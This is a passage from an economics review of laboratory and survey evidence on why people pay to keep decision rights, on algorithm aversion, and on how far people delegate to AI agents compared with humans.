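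The same reasoning applies to her feelings about the other person's earnings, which affect both her demand and her prices. But the method assumes that she judges a gamble the same way when she sets a minimum effort as when she names a price. If she doesn't, her two prices could differ even if she doesn't care about control.

### What the principals chose

Bartling and colleagues collected these choices from 69 principals, who met a different agent in each game. On average, the principals valued the delegation gambles 16.7 percent more than the control gambles, and 83 percent of them placed a positive value on the decision right. In each game they saw both gambles and could change their choices before confirming them, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood what they were demanding.

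The delegation gambles were worth only 7.1 percent more when compared by expected value. Risk aversion may explain the gap between the two figures. Cautious people, like the principal with logarithmic satisfaction, will accept a delegation gamble with a lower expected value because it spares them the effort cost when the project fails. The expected-value figure therefore understates how much they want to keep the right.

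Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making*, repeated the experiment in Cologne with the original instructions and software. Their 60 individual principals valued the decision right at 17.0 percent, almost the same as in the original. Thirty pairs of principals who decided jointly over a chat averaged 17.6 percent. The average was 8.6 percent among the 21 pairs in which both members were content with how they had reached decisions, and 38.7 percent among the nine in which at least one member had felt excluded or given up. This contrast is only suggestive, because the second group was small and the researchers sorted the pairs by their answers to a questionnaire after the experiment.

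### Stakes and conflicts of interest

Games 6 to 10 repeated games 1 to 5 with all payoffs and effort costs doubled. The intrinsic value in points rose roughly in proportion, staying at about the same share of the stakes. This is evidence that a fixed value of a few pence per decision does not explain why the London premium exceeded the one in the quiz. However, the intrinsic value would double automatically for a principal who made the same choices at both stake levels and valued the doubled gambles at twice as much. Doubling the stakes within one session is also weak evidence about decisions worth a hundred times more.

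The games also varied the conflict of interest between the principal and the agent. In game 5 both versions of the project pay the principal the same, so there is no conflict. In games 1 and 2 she loses a quarter of her gain from success if the agent's version goes ahead, and in games 3 and 4 she loses half. The table gives the choices of a principal who cares only about expected points. Its last column shows the intrinsic value a principal would appear to place on the decision right if she followed a simple rule of thumb and demanded that the agent work as hard as she would herself.

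| Game | Her points from her own version | Her points from the agent's version | Her best effort | Lowest agent effort worth accepting | Expected points either way | Apparent value if she demands her own effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 190 | 60 | 40 | 136 | 13% |
| 2 | 280 | 235 | 90 | 60 | 181 | 22% |
| 3 | 180 | 140 | 40 | 40 | 116 | 0% |
| 4 | 220 | 160 | 60 | 60 | 136 | 0% |
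| 5 | 260 | 260 | 80 | 40 | 164 | 39% |

Bartling and colleagues suspected that conflict might add to a decision right's appeal, since some political scientists speak of power only when one party's choice goes against another's interests. But they found that principals valued the right less when the conflict was high.

The rule of thumb in the last column is a less interesting possible explanation for this result. Principals may think it fair to ask of the agent what they would do themselves, and those who follow this rule will appear to value the right highly where the conflict is small and not at all where it is large. If even some principals did this, the measured value would fall as the conflict grew, without any change in how anyone felt about control.

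The rule cannot easily explain why the value is positive. Among the individual principals in Cologne, the value was significantly above zero in all ten games, including those where the rule predicts nothing. Careless answers don't explain it either. In game 4, a principal who picked her demand at random would ask for about 50 on average, less than the 60 she needs to break even. The rule could still explain part of the value if principals work too hard when in charge, as they did in the card game. In game 4, for example, a principal who works at 70 and demands 70 appears to value the right at 5 percent.

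### Fear of losing the right and faith in one's luck

Principals held the decision right at the start of each game, so they may have treated delegating as a loss. Loss-averse people often ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A loss-averse principal could therefore demand high effort from the agent even if she would not have paid for the right had the agent owned it first.

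Another possibility is the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence events that depend on chance. The player who ended up with the decision right could roll the dice that determined whether the project succeeded. A principal might keep the right because she thinks the project is more likely to succeed if she rolls the dice herself.

Bartling and colleagues measured both tendencies in separate tasks and found that neither correlated with the value a principal placed on the decision right. Buffat and colleagues also found no correlation. Either tendency is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation but could still have a modest influence, because with 69 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.24 to be statistically significant. A test of loss aversion over money may also miss the reluctance to give up something as abstract as a right to decide.

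### Choosing between two equally good lotteries

In the project game, a decision right includes the power to affect another person's earnings and the duty to pay for effort. Freundt and colleagues wanted to isolate the desire to make a choice about one's own earnings instead of having someone else make it. Their two-step method removes the effort, the conflict of interest and the effect on anyone else's pay.

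The participant first makes ten choices between two lotteries, A and B. In every choice, lottery A pays 1,600 points with 75 percent probability and 600 points otherwise, for an expected value of 1,350. Lottery B pays either 600 points or a larger prize X with equal probability, and X varies between 1,890 and 2,840 across the choices. Someone who cares only about expected points is indifferent when X is 2,100. A risk-averse person needs a larger X to be indifferent, and someone with the logarithmic satisfaction described earlier would need about 2,610.

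After most choices, a computer program selects the value of X that will reveal most about the participant's indifference point and how consistently she chooses. It may offer a prize so large that she should choose lottery B if her earlier answers were sound. If she turns it down, the program lowers its estimate of her consistency and checks her indifference point again. Ten choices are enough to locate a perfectly consistent participant's indifference value to within 10 points, which are worth less than a penny.

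In the second step, the participant faces lottery A and the version of lottery B that she should find exactly as good. She makes ten more decisions, each between choosing a lottery herself at a stated price and letting another participant choose for her at no cost. Prices go up to 600 points, and some are negative, meaning she receives a bonus for choosing. Her decisions show how much she would pay to choose, or how large a bonus she would need to do so.

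If she is indifferent between the lotteries, she has no financial reason to pay to keep the choice. Neither lottery is better for her, so overconfidence and distrust give her no reason to pay. Not knowing which lottery the delegate will pick doesn't matter to her, so ambiguity aversion gives her no reason either. The delegate receives a fixed payment, so she cannot help or harm them by keeping the choice.

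### Who pays to choose and who pays not to

Freundt and colleagues recruited participants on the online platform Prolific in June 2021 and January 2022. Most participants in the first round were from Europe. The 1,422 people in the main analysis were willing to pay an average of 67 points to choose, or 5.0 percent of the expected value of lottery A. Those points were worth less than seven pence, and only one of the ten decisions in this step counted for payment.

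The average combines opposite preferences. Of the participants, 53.8 percent would pay to choose, on average 184 points, or 14 percent of the expected value. Another 27.1 percent would pay not to choose, on average 119 points, or 9 percent. The remaining 19.1 percent behaved as a purely instrumental model predicts, delegating whenever choosing had a price and choosing whenever it came with a bonus. The median participant would pay 12 points, so participants who valued the choice highly account for much of the average.

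Participants' other characteristics do little to predict which group they belong to. Men would pay about 34 points more than women on average. People who described themselves as willing to take risks would also pay more, the opposite of what one would expect if participants kept the choice out of caution. Freundt and colleagues also gave the June participants standard psychological questionnaires, including one on how much they like to be in control and another on how far they feel they control their own lives. None of the scores usefully predicted how much a person would pay to choose.

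In May 2022, Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with students at the University of Fribourg, where the points were worth more. One student in each of 13 sessions served as the delegate for the others, which left just over 120 usable participants. They would pay 43 points on average, and the median was zero. The average was lower than online, but not statistically significantly so.

| Group | Average price in points | Would pay to choose | Zero | Would pay not to choose |
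|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, main analysis (1,422) | 67 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Online, most consistent (696) | 76 | 54.7% | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Online, without exclusions (1,792) | 74 | 55.5% | 18.5% | 26.1% |
| Fribourg laboratory (123) | 43 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

### Were participants really indifferent?

The result depends on participants being indifferent between the two lotteries. If the program miscalculated someone's point of indifference, one lottery will be better for her, and she has an ordinary reason to pay for the choice.

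For the typical participant, the estimate of X could be off by about 25 points. With an error that large, one lottery would be worth 12.5 points more than the other in expected value. If a delegate picked the worse one half the time, the participant would lose about 6 points on average, less than a tenth of the average price of 67. Freundt and colleagues made a fuller calculation that accounts for each person's consistency and attitude to risk. For the most consistent participants, the remaining benefit of choosing was less than 1 percent of the value of the lotteries.

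These participants, nearly half of the sample, would pay 5.6 percent on average, slightly more than everyone else. If errors in the estimates had created the preference, it should have been weaker among the people with the most accurate estimates. Errors probably did inflate the price among the 4 percent who chose almost at random, who would pay 96 points on average. Errors may also have inflated it among 370 people whom Freundt and colleagues left out of the main analysis because their choices revealed no point of indifference. Freundt and colleagues report in the *Online Appendix* that this group would pay 101 points. Adding them to the sample barely changes the shares of people who would pay to choose or pay not to choose.

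Another check is which lottery participants took when they kept the choice. Of 743 who kept it, 49.3 percent took lottery A and 50.7 percent took lottery B, and a higher prize in lottery B did not make them more likely to take it. This rules out a general bias towards one lottery. It is weaker evidence that each participant was indifferent, because the split would also be even if half slightly preferred A and half slightly preferred B.

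A participant who thinks others choose badly may also doubt that the delegate's pick is as good as her own. In the full June sample of 791 people, how much a person would pay to choose was unrelated to four measures of trust. Among the roughly 600 more consistent participants, those who would pay more had slightly less faith in other people's decisions. This weak link appeared for only one of the four measures.

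Distrust or an error in the point of indifference can only make choosing more attractive than it should be, so neither can explain why 27.1 percent of participants would pay to have somebody else choose. This group might be slightly larger if the measurements were perfect.

### A dislike of randomness

Participants could not predict what the delegate would choose, so to them delegating may have looked much like tossing a coin between the two lotteries. Some people may dislike this extra layer of chance, even when they are happy with either lottery. They would pay to choose for themselves even if they did not value autonomy. Others may like to mix two equally good options, and they would pay to delegate. Freundt and colleagues state that they cannot tell from their experiment whether a taste for autonomy or an attitude to randomisation drives the choices.

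One pattern in the data suggests that a liking for randomisation plays some part. Participants who were moderately consistent in the first step would pay the least to choose, 44 points on average, and 34 percent of them would pay not to choose, compared with 22 percent of the most consistent group. People who like to randomise would tend to switch back and forth between lotteries of nearly equal value, so the program would rate them as moderately consistent. But valuing choice could also make people more consistent, because those who value it may take more care and contradict themselves less.

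However, participants would pay less to choose when the alternative was a real coin toss than when it was a human delegate. Attitudes to randomisation alone would not obviously explain this difference, although the coin had known odds and the delegate did not.

This objection does not apply in the same way to the project game. The principal there compares two specific gambles, and delegating at her chosen minimum gives her one of them with known odds, so nobody picks between equally good options on her behalf.

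### Why 16.7 percent and 5.0 percent are not comparable

Freundt and colleagues' figure for the intrinsic value of deciding is lower by more than two thirds, though their narrower design may not be the reason. They attribute the difference to a method that isolates a single motive and removes more of the other influences, including ambiguity. Ambiguity is a more plausible explanation for the quiz than for the project game, in which principals compared gambles with known odds. Isolating a single motive is a better explanation for the project game, because a principal there also gained power over another person's earnings.

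Part of the difference arises because Bartling and colleagues divided by the price that principals put on the control gamble, while Freundt and colleagues divided by an expected value. Dividing by expected value in the project game gives 7.1 percent, much closer to 5.0. Both percentages also depend on how much guaranteed money the designers included. Every participant in the lottery experiment was sure of at least 600 points before paying for the choice. If those points are left out, the average price of 67 points is about 9 percent of the remaining 750. A designer could halve or double the percentage by changing the guaranteed payment, even if people would pay the same number of points to choose.

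The two experiments also differed in how much the decisions mattered. In the project game, the principal's choices of version and effort affected her earnings, so the right to make them had instrumental value as well. In the lottery experiment, Freundt and colleagues deliberately gave the choice no instrumental value. If people value the right to decide more when the decision has consequences, this method will underestimate the intrinsic value of decision rights outside the laboratory.

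The shares of people who value control, 83 percent and 53.8 percent, are also hard to compare. Bartling and colleagues calculated a difference between prices, which will rarely be exactly zero, so nearly everyone has either a positive or a negative value. Freundt and colleagues counted a participant as neutral if she delegated at every price and chose at every bonus. Some of the people they counted as neutral might have had a slightly positive value in the project game.

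## Why people pay for control, and whether it is a mistake

In the lottery experiment, keeping the choice gave participants no power over anyone else's earnings, yet on average they paid to keep it. People might pay for control because they enjoy power over others, or because they dislike other people interfering in their affairs. They might want to carry out their own decisions even when nobody else is involved, a motive known as self-reliance. They might want to cause a result themselves, even if it would be the same without them. Or they might expect a better outcome because they overestimate their influence over it, which is called the illusion of control. Paying because of this false belief is a mistake, but people who pay for the other reasons may be getting what they want.

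### Replacing the agent with a computer program

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated Bartling and colleagues' project game in three versions with students in France and Japan. In the first, the agent was another student, as in the original. In the second, a computer program replaced the agent, and the principal's choices affected nobody else. In the third, the program made the agent's decisions, but a passive student received the agent's earnings.

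The program always picked the version of the project that paid the agent's side more, and it drew its effort at random from 0 to 100. Principals knew this, and each played against only one kind of agent. The table gives the average value, in points, that they placed on the decision right. In France, 100 points were worth €2.50.

| Who decides if the principal delegates | Who else has earnings at stake | Motives that could apply | France | Japan |
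|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student | That student | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A program | A passive student | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A program | Nobody | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

The first row minus the second measures independence, the wish to be free of another person's decisions. The difference is −1.1 points in France and −12.1 in Japan. The second row minus the third measures power, which is 5.9 points in France and −9.5 in Japan. The third row alone measures self-reliance, the only motive that differs from zero at the usual level of significance. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that self-reliance drives the value of decision rights in both countries. They had expected independence and power to matter as well.

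The estimates are too imprecise to show that independence and power have no value. Based on the standard errors, the value in France could plausibly be between −14 and 12 points for independence and between −7 and 18 for power. In Japan, the two motives together had a clearly significant effect, lowering the value of the decision right by 21.6 points. Japanese principals apparently gave up the right more readily to a person than to a program.

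The estimate for independence in France may also be too low if principals expected student agents to be generous. French students did pick the version that was better for the principal in 32 percent of the games with a conflict of interest. But French principals did not demand significantly less effort from students than from the program.

The figure for self-reliance includes everything that remains when no other person is present, including any error caused by the method. An error that affects all three versions equally cancels out of the other two figures but stays in this one. If principals weighted probabilities in the usual distorted way when they priced gambles, but not when they played the game, they would seem to value the right at 9.5 points in France and 6 in Japan. This could explain up to a quarter of the value attributed to self-reliance.

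Principals might also have disliked depending on a program that acted at random. Ferreira and colleagues checked this with another 172 principals. For some of them, the program chose a known effort level, either 50 or 60, with 95 percent probability. Making the program this predictable did not significantly lower the value of the decision right in either country.

### Paying to keep others out

Neri and Rommeswinkel (*Decision Rights*, 2018) reached a different conclusion with 244 students in Cologne. In their game, one player bids for the right to pick a card that determines what both players earn. If her bid is at least as high as a randomly drawn price, she pays that price and picks. Otherwise the other player picks, without knowing which card the bidder would prefer.

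Suppose her good card pays 75 points and her bad card 25. If she picks, she is sure of 75. If the other player picks, she has an even chance of either amount, or 50 on average. The right to pick is worth 25 points to someone who cares only about expected earnings, and somewhat more to a cautious person. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured caution with separate lottery questions and found that participants bid more than their caution could justify. The excess averaged about 20 percent of the difference between the good and the bad payoff, or 10 points in this example.

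To test whether participants were paying for power, the experimenters fixed the other player's earnings in half of the rounds, so that winning the decision right gave no power over that player's earnings. Bids hardly changed. To test whether participants were paying for freedom of choice, they ran sessions in which the winning bidder found only one card, which always paid her the high amount. Winning left her nothing to choose but kept the other player from choosing for her. Participants did not bid less in these sessions, and in most rounds they bid significantly more than participants in one of the two conditions with a real choice. Depending on the specification, a dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 percent of participants.

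These results are hard to reconcile with those from France and Japan. If people mainly dislike interference from others, the decision right should have lost value when a program replaced the student agent, but it did not. If they mainly want to carry out their own decisions, they should have bid less when they had no decision to carry out. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the wish to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the wish for independence, whereas the mere opportunity to choose does not.

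Each experiment also lacks the condition that would best test its explanation. In Cologne, the alternative to winning was always another person's choice, so the analysis attributes any overbidding common to all conditions to interference. Participants who were more cautious in the auction than in the lottery questions would produce the same pattern. In France and Japan, the principal always had a decision to carry out. Both sets of results would fit a broader dislike of having another person or a program determine one's earnings, but neither experiment tested this.

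### Power over others

Both experiments found little sign of a taste for power, but neither was well suited to detecting one. In the Cologne experiment, a player who won the decision right did not know which card the other player preferred, so she could not deliberately help or harm him. In the project game, the principal affected the agent's earnings mainly as a side effect of pursuing her own.

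Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) studied power more directly in *Preferences for Power* and found that a substantial share of participants accepted lower earnings to determine what others earned. Some people therefore seem to value power for its own sake, even if this explains little of what people pay to control their own earnings. Ferreira and colleagues add that power can also bring status and recognition outside the laboratory.

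### Choosing between two unmarked boxes

In *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, Sloof and von Siemens (2014) offered 138 participants a decision right that was clearly useless. Participants first spent five minutes adding numbers and five minutes counting letters. Almost all preferred adding, which also earned them more. Everyone then had to repeat one of the tasks, determined by a choice between Task A and Task B, but no participant knew which label stood for which task. They could pay up to 50 cents to make the choice themselves instead of leaving it to another participant.

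About 26 percent of participants believed they were more likely to get their preferred task if they chose for themselves. They would pay 26.4 cents for control on average, compared with 16.1 cents for everyone else. Another 53 percent correctly stated that the chance was exactly half whoever chose, but they would still pay 15.1 cents on average. Most of this group would pay nothing, so the average comes from a minority who would pay for control despite knowing that it didn't improve their chances.

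Sloof and von Siemens attribute at least 44 percent of the total willingness to pay to the illusion of control. A simpler calculation gives 16 percent. If the participants with an illusion had paid 15.1 cents, as those with correct beliefs did, the overall average would have fallen from 18.8 cents to about 15.9.

It is also unclear whether the belief causes people to pay. The experimenters elicited beliefs with the same kind of lottery procedure as in the quiz experiment, which gives people who enjoy choosing a reason to overstate their chances. Some of the apparent illusion may therefore be a taste for control. In France and Japan, Ferreira and colleagues measured the illusion by letting principals pay to stop a pair of rolling dice themselves. Principals who paid more to stop the dice did not value the decision right significantly more.

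### Insisting on one's own solution

*Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2019) reports an experiment in which false beliefs about the outcome could not be a reason to pay for control. One participant, the solver, submitted an answer to a logic puzzle. An observer, who did not know whether the answer was right, could pay to replace it with the correct one. The solver then learned whether her answer was correct and decided whether she would pay 10 cents to have it used if the observer chose to replace it. If she was right, the two answers were identical and earned her the same bonus. Her decision did not affect the observer's earnings.

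Of the 225 solvers with a correct answer, 22 percent paid. To see how many might have paid by accident, the experimenters also offered most participants a worthless option at the same price, and only 3.5 percent of the solvers bought it. In the 2019 sessions, those who insisted on their own answer were willing to pay €2.10 on average, about a quarter of the bonus for solving the puzzle.

The experimenters varied what the observer found out. When he learned only whether the solver had rejected his help, 24 percent of solvers rejected it. When he also learned that the solver's answer was correct, 26 percent did, so solvers were apparently not trying to prove their competence. When he learned that the answer was correct but not whether the solver had rejected his help, the share fell to 14 percent. Lübbecke and Schnedler infer that some solvers wanted the observer to know they had found the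 answer themselves, while others cared about authorship even if nobody found out. The evidence for the first group is weak, since the fall is only just significant in a one-sided test.

More than three quarters of the solvers accepted the help, so authorship mattered only to a minority. The instructions also described the help as "interference" that the solver could "resist", which may have encouraged some people to reject it and discouraged others. Still, neither overconfidence nor an illusion of control can explain why some solvers paid, because they knew that their answers were right and that paying would not change their bonus.

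### Teams and firms

Firms often give decisions to teams, and earlier research had found that teams behave more like the money-maximisers of economics textbooks than individuals do. Buffat and colleagues therefore expected teams to value decision rights less. Only pairs that worked together smoothly valued them less than individuals did, and in four of the ten games the value these pairs placed on them did not differ significantly from zero. Pairs with a dissatisfied member valued them more than individuals did, so the average across all pairs was about the same as for individuals.

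The chat records support this division. Members of smooth pairs made the same first proposal for the agent's minimum effort 89 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent in the other pairs. They confirmed a proposal without first discussing it in 10 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent in the other pairs.

The wish for control may have caused the conflict, rather than the reverse, because two people who both badly want to decide are likely to clash. The measure may also be invalid for a divided team. If one member dominated when the pair set its minimum effort and the other dominated when it priced the gambles, the resulting value does not reflect either member's preference.

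Moving decisions from individuals to pairs would not have reduced the average value placed on control. A firm might gain from teams that talk before they decide, but it would have to know how to create them.

When a manager keeps a decision because she values control, the owners bear most of the cost. Suppose she receives 2 percent of profits and would give up €1,000 to make a certain decision herself. She will keep it unless delegating would raise profits by more than €50,000. If delegating would raise profits by exactly that amount, keeping the decision costs the owners €49,000, even though she may be making no mistake by her own standards. The owners can recover some of this loss if she accepts a lower salary in return for making her own decisions.

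The motive also affects how a firm can satisfy its managers. A manager who wants power needs subordinates, while one who wants self-reliance only needs to make some decisions herself. Ferreira and colleagues argue that firms can adopt flatter structures if self-reliance is the main motive.

### A purchase or a loss?

Under-delegation is defined by payoffs, so it need not be a mistake. Suppose the van buyer would pay up to €200 for the satisfaction of haggling herself. If haggling costs her €150 more than sending the agent, she under-delegates but is €50 better off by her own standards. If it costs her €300 more but she believes it costs €150 more, she makes the same choice and is €100 worse off. The dispute over welfare is about which of these buyers the participants in the experiments resemble.

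The main evidence that people really prefer control is that some paid for it when a mistaken belief could not explain their choice. The solvers knew their answers were correct, and many participants in the task experiment paid to choose while stating that their choice would not improve their chances. People also respond to the price of control as they do to the price of other goods. In the quiz, participants bet on themselves less often when it cost them more. The value people place on control is also fairly stable. Principals in France and Japan who valued the right highly in one game tended to do so in the others, though the correlation was only moderate.

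On this view, a solver who gives up €2.10 has bought something, just as if she had spent the money on a cappuccino. Lübbecke and Schnedler note that a cappuccino cost €2.00 at an upmarket coffee shop. An economist who looks only at her earnings would count both purchases as losses.

But false beliefs are also common. In the quiz, overconfidence explained more of participants' excess betting on themselves than the wish for control did. Participants who had not stated probabilities, and so did not have them on the screen, bet on themselves more often. If people stop paying for control once they see what it costs them, they probably did not want it that much.

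Habit is harder to test. Outside the laboratory, people who give up a decision usually give up some influence over the result, so keeping decisions is often a sensible rule. Participants may follow it even when an experimenter has made the decision worthless. Practice should weaken such a habit. In the 50-round card game, delegation did rise at first, but it then levelled off with half of the principals still mostly keeping authority. Habit or inexperience could explain the early reluctance to delegate, but it explains the remaining reluctance less convincingly. Participants in London knew roughly how often they had chosen badly, but this does not rule out habit, since people can be aware of a habit and still follow it.

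Psychologists have credited even an illusion of control with mental and physical benefits, and have inferred that even trivial choices can improve welfare. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), who describe this work, ran experiments that led them to doubt that choosing creates the illusion. If they are right, a designer cannot count on meaningless choices to make people feel better.

A mixture of error and a preference for control fits the evidence better than either alone. In several of the experiments, the preference is strongest in a minority of people, and errors add to what people give up. The proportions probably vary by decision, since overconfidence can affect choices more in a quiz than between two equally good lotteries.

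### What each view recommends for the design of an agent

If control is a real preference, a designer should reduce the money people lose by exercising it. The agent could search the market and bring the buyer two or three good offers, leaving the final choice to her. She would then give up less money for the same satisfaction. The right design depends on why she wants control. A buyer who values self-reliance needs her choice to affect the outcome. One who dislikes interference may be happy with an agent that follows a rule she has set in advance, and one who cares about authorship may accept a deal more readily if it builds on her own proposal.

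If she keeps decisions because of a false belief, these features cater to that belief and may prolong it. The designer should instead show her how her results compare with the agent's, and let her try delegating small decisions first. A false belief would also be a reason to make delegation the default, provided she can easily take the decision back.

A designer who does not know why a buyer keeps a decision for herself can tell her what keeping it is likely to cost and then respect her choice. The buyer who thought haggling cost €150 would learn that it costs €300 and send the agent instead. A buyer who values control at €400 would still haggle, knowing that it costs her €300.

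This works only if whoever estimates the cost is honest. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) models how policymakers can exploit people's mistakes to justify intervening. A supplier who earns a fee on every deal delegated to its agent is similarly tempted to treat a buyer's reluctance to delegate as an error, so the buyer has reason to want the estimate from someone who earns nothing when she delegates.

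## Whether people pay as much to keep control from a machine

A buyer who won't let software negotiate for a van may distrust software, or she may want to negotiate herself. If she only distrusts software, she will use an equally good human broker, but if she wants to decide for herself, she will turn down the broker too.

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than the person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015 to describe people who avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Someone with a control premium would avoid any delegate, whether or not it was an algorithm. The London experiment could not separate the two motives because all its advisers were algorithms.

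### The same decision offered to an AI and to a person

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, with money at stake, in which each participant stated her willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. One experiment was on hiring, chosen as an example of a social decision, and the other was on forecasting, chosen as an example of an analytical one. The experiments also differed in how many decisions participants faced.

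Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human agent, even when they knew that the agents performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. A firm that wants its staff to use an algorithm should therefore address their concerns about control as well as their trust in the technology.

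The comparison between the agents is good evidence against a special distrust of AI. Participants who overrate their own skill at hiring, or who keep decisions out of habit, will be too reluctant to delegate to either agent. Because each participant judged both agents, these tendencies largely cancel out when the agents are compared. But they could still explain some of the underuse of both agents, which is the evidence for a general wish to decide.

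*Measuring preferences for algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) proposed measuring algorithm aversion with a menu of choices that vary how much a person earns or loses by ceding control. Suppose an experimenter offers such a menu for a forecast that pays €10 if it is right. The participant knows that she is right 60 percent of the time and that an AI and another person are each right 75 percent of the time. Delegating to either is worth €1.50 more on average than deciding herself, so if she cares only about expected money, she will pay any fee below €1.50 to delegate.

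Now suppose she will pay at most €0.50 to delegate to the AI, and will delegate to the human only for a bonus of at least €0.30. Her reluctance is then worth €1.00 for the AI and €1.80 for the human. She clearly doesn't dislike the AI more than the human, but the two prices aren't enough to tell how much of her reluctance is a wish to decide. That wish could account for the whole €1.00, or for only €0.40, with distrust of machines making up the other €0.60 and distrust of people making up €1.40 of the €1.80.

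If she overrates herself, even the €1.00 overstates how much she dislikes delegating. A participant who thinks she is right 70 percent of the time expects to gain only €0.50 from delegating, so her maximum fee should be exactly €0.50. Telling people how well an agent performs helps only if they also know how well they perform themselves. In the 2024 experiment, information about the algorithm's performance made participants more willing to rely on it when doing so was more expensive, but they still used it too little.

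### When people think the machine will decide better

Participants may also prefer an AI to a human because they think it is more competent. This preference is instrumental, and it would appear even if giving up control to a machine felt as bad as giving it up to a person.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found a clear preference for delegating to an AI over another person, as they had predicted. Earlier research suggested the opposite, because people usually say that machines should not make moral decisions. Participants chose between two real donations, a default of $5 for a mosquito net for one child and an alternative of $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The experimenters carried out the choice of one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant. Those who delegated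 never learned which donation went ahead.

The first study had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe. The second had 894 participants from Germany and 3,949 from the United States, and for some of them the whole decision was hypothetical.

| Study and type of decision | Delegated when the delegate was an AI | Delegated when the delegate was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
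| Germany and United States, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Germany and United States, hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most participants kept the decision regardless of who or what the delegate was, as they did in the London experiment. But keeping it was not under-delegation, because there was no correct donation and the decision did not affect the participant's own earnings.

The reasons participants gave in Karlsruhe suggest that beliefs about competence account for much of the gap. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 30 wrote that it would make a better decision, while only one of the 27 who delegated to a person gave this reason. That difference of 29 is most of the 41-person gap in delegation. Participants had no information suggesting that the AI would decide better, and Hüholt and Szech had in fact trained it to imitate participants who chose for themselves.

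Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people convince themselves that the AI is competent because they want to avoid making the decision. In the second study, they asked all participants to rate AI's ability to make such decisions on a five-point scale. Among participants who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The difference is small, but fixed opinions about AI would not easily explain it, since participants were randomly assigned to real or hypothetical donations.

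A decision right can thus be a burden, and delegating to a machine may relieve people of it more completely than delegating to a person. Participants who delegated felt less responsible than those who did not, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. People who found the decision very difficult also delegated more often (41.0 percent) than those who found it very easy (16.8 percent). Some of the preference for AI may therefore come from people who would rather not decide at all, like the 27.1 percent who would pay not to choose in the lottery experiment. That preference does not show that people who like to decide object less to giving up control to a machine than to a person.

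### Surveys that point the other way

In surveys, people often prefer human decision-makers to algorithms. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should decide in each of ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred the human.

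A wish to decide for themselves cannot explain this result, because the respondents would not have made the decision in either case. The result is evidence that people prefer human deciders as such, at least when the stakes are high. It does not show how much a person would pay to make a decision herself rather than leave it to an algorithm.

The donation experiment suggests that hypothetical questions also understate people's willingness to use machines. The AI's lead over the human delegate was about 14 percentage points when the donation was real and 5 when it was hypothetical. People's role may matter as well, because someone considering how a hospital should treat patients can object to a machine without having to do the work herself, while someone who has to make the decision may welcome the help. The human alternative also differed. Kaiser and colleagues told some respondents about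 the human decider's expertise, while the human delegate in the donation experiment was another participant about whom nobody knew anything.

In *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, Wiesenfeld and Nov found a similar split in the advice people want. When asked about guidance on health and finance questions, people said they wanted a list of options and a recommendation from a human expert, but only the options from an AI. This does not necessarily show a stronger wish to keep control from machines, because a person who does not want a machine's opinion may still be happy to let it carry out a task, and one who welcomes an expert's recommendation can still reject it.

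### Keeping part of the decision

In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This result became a standard argument for giving users some control. It also suggests that people did not object purely to the machine, because the forecasts still came from the same algorithm. But users may expect their corrections to make the forecasts more accurate, so the result alone does not show that they value control for its own sake.

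More recent work treats control as one feature of a delegate among several. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested 841 participants across three conjoint experiments. In a conjoint experiment, participants compare options that combine several features, and the researcher infers from their choices how much each feature matters. Here the options were algorithms and humans that differed in how much say they left the participant and how large a benefit they offered. The decisions were about money or romance.

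This design helps because the features usually occur together outside the laboratory. A buyer may prefer a broker to a program because the broker calls her before closing the deal, and she might choose a program that also asked her first. Schaap and colleagues found little evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. Participants' choice of delegate depended on both their say in the decision and the benefits, and the relative importance of the two varied with the context.

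Schaap and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for telling participants less about the algorithm's expertise or accuracy than about the human's. Someone who prefers a doctor to "a computer" may be comparing a trained professional with a machine of unknown quality. The donation experiment is open to the reverse objection, because Hüholt and Szech said equally little about both delegates and participants made assumptions that favoured the AI.

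Surveys about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, suggest that people care most about having the final say. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults each judged nine possible uses, one from each of nine areas of life, out of 45 in total. The paper reports that many respondents were content for an AI to do much of the work as long as they stayed involved, supervised it or had final authority. Respondents wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more or expected it to save them money, and less if they feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling.

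The concern about fulfilment is closest to an intrinsic value, although people may find fulfilment in doing the activity rather than in making the decision. A person who enjoys cooking might let an AI choose the recipe and still refuse to let a robot cook. The respondents also gave up nothing by asking for final authority, so their answers don't show what they would pay for it.

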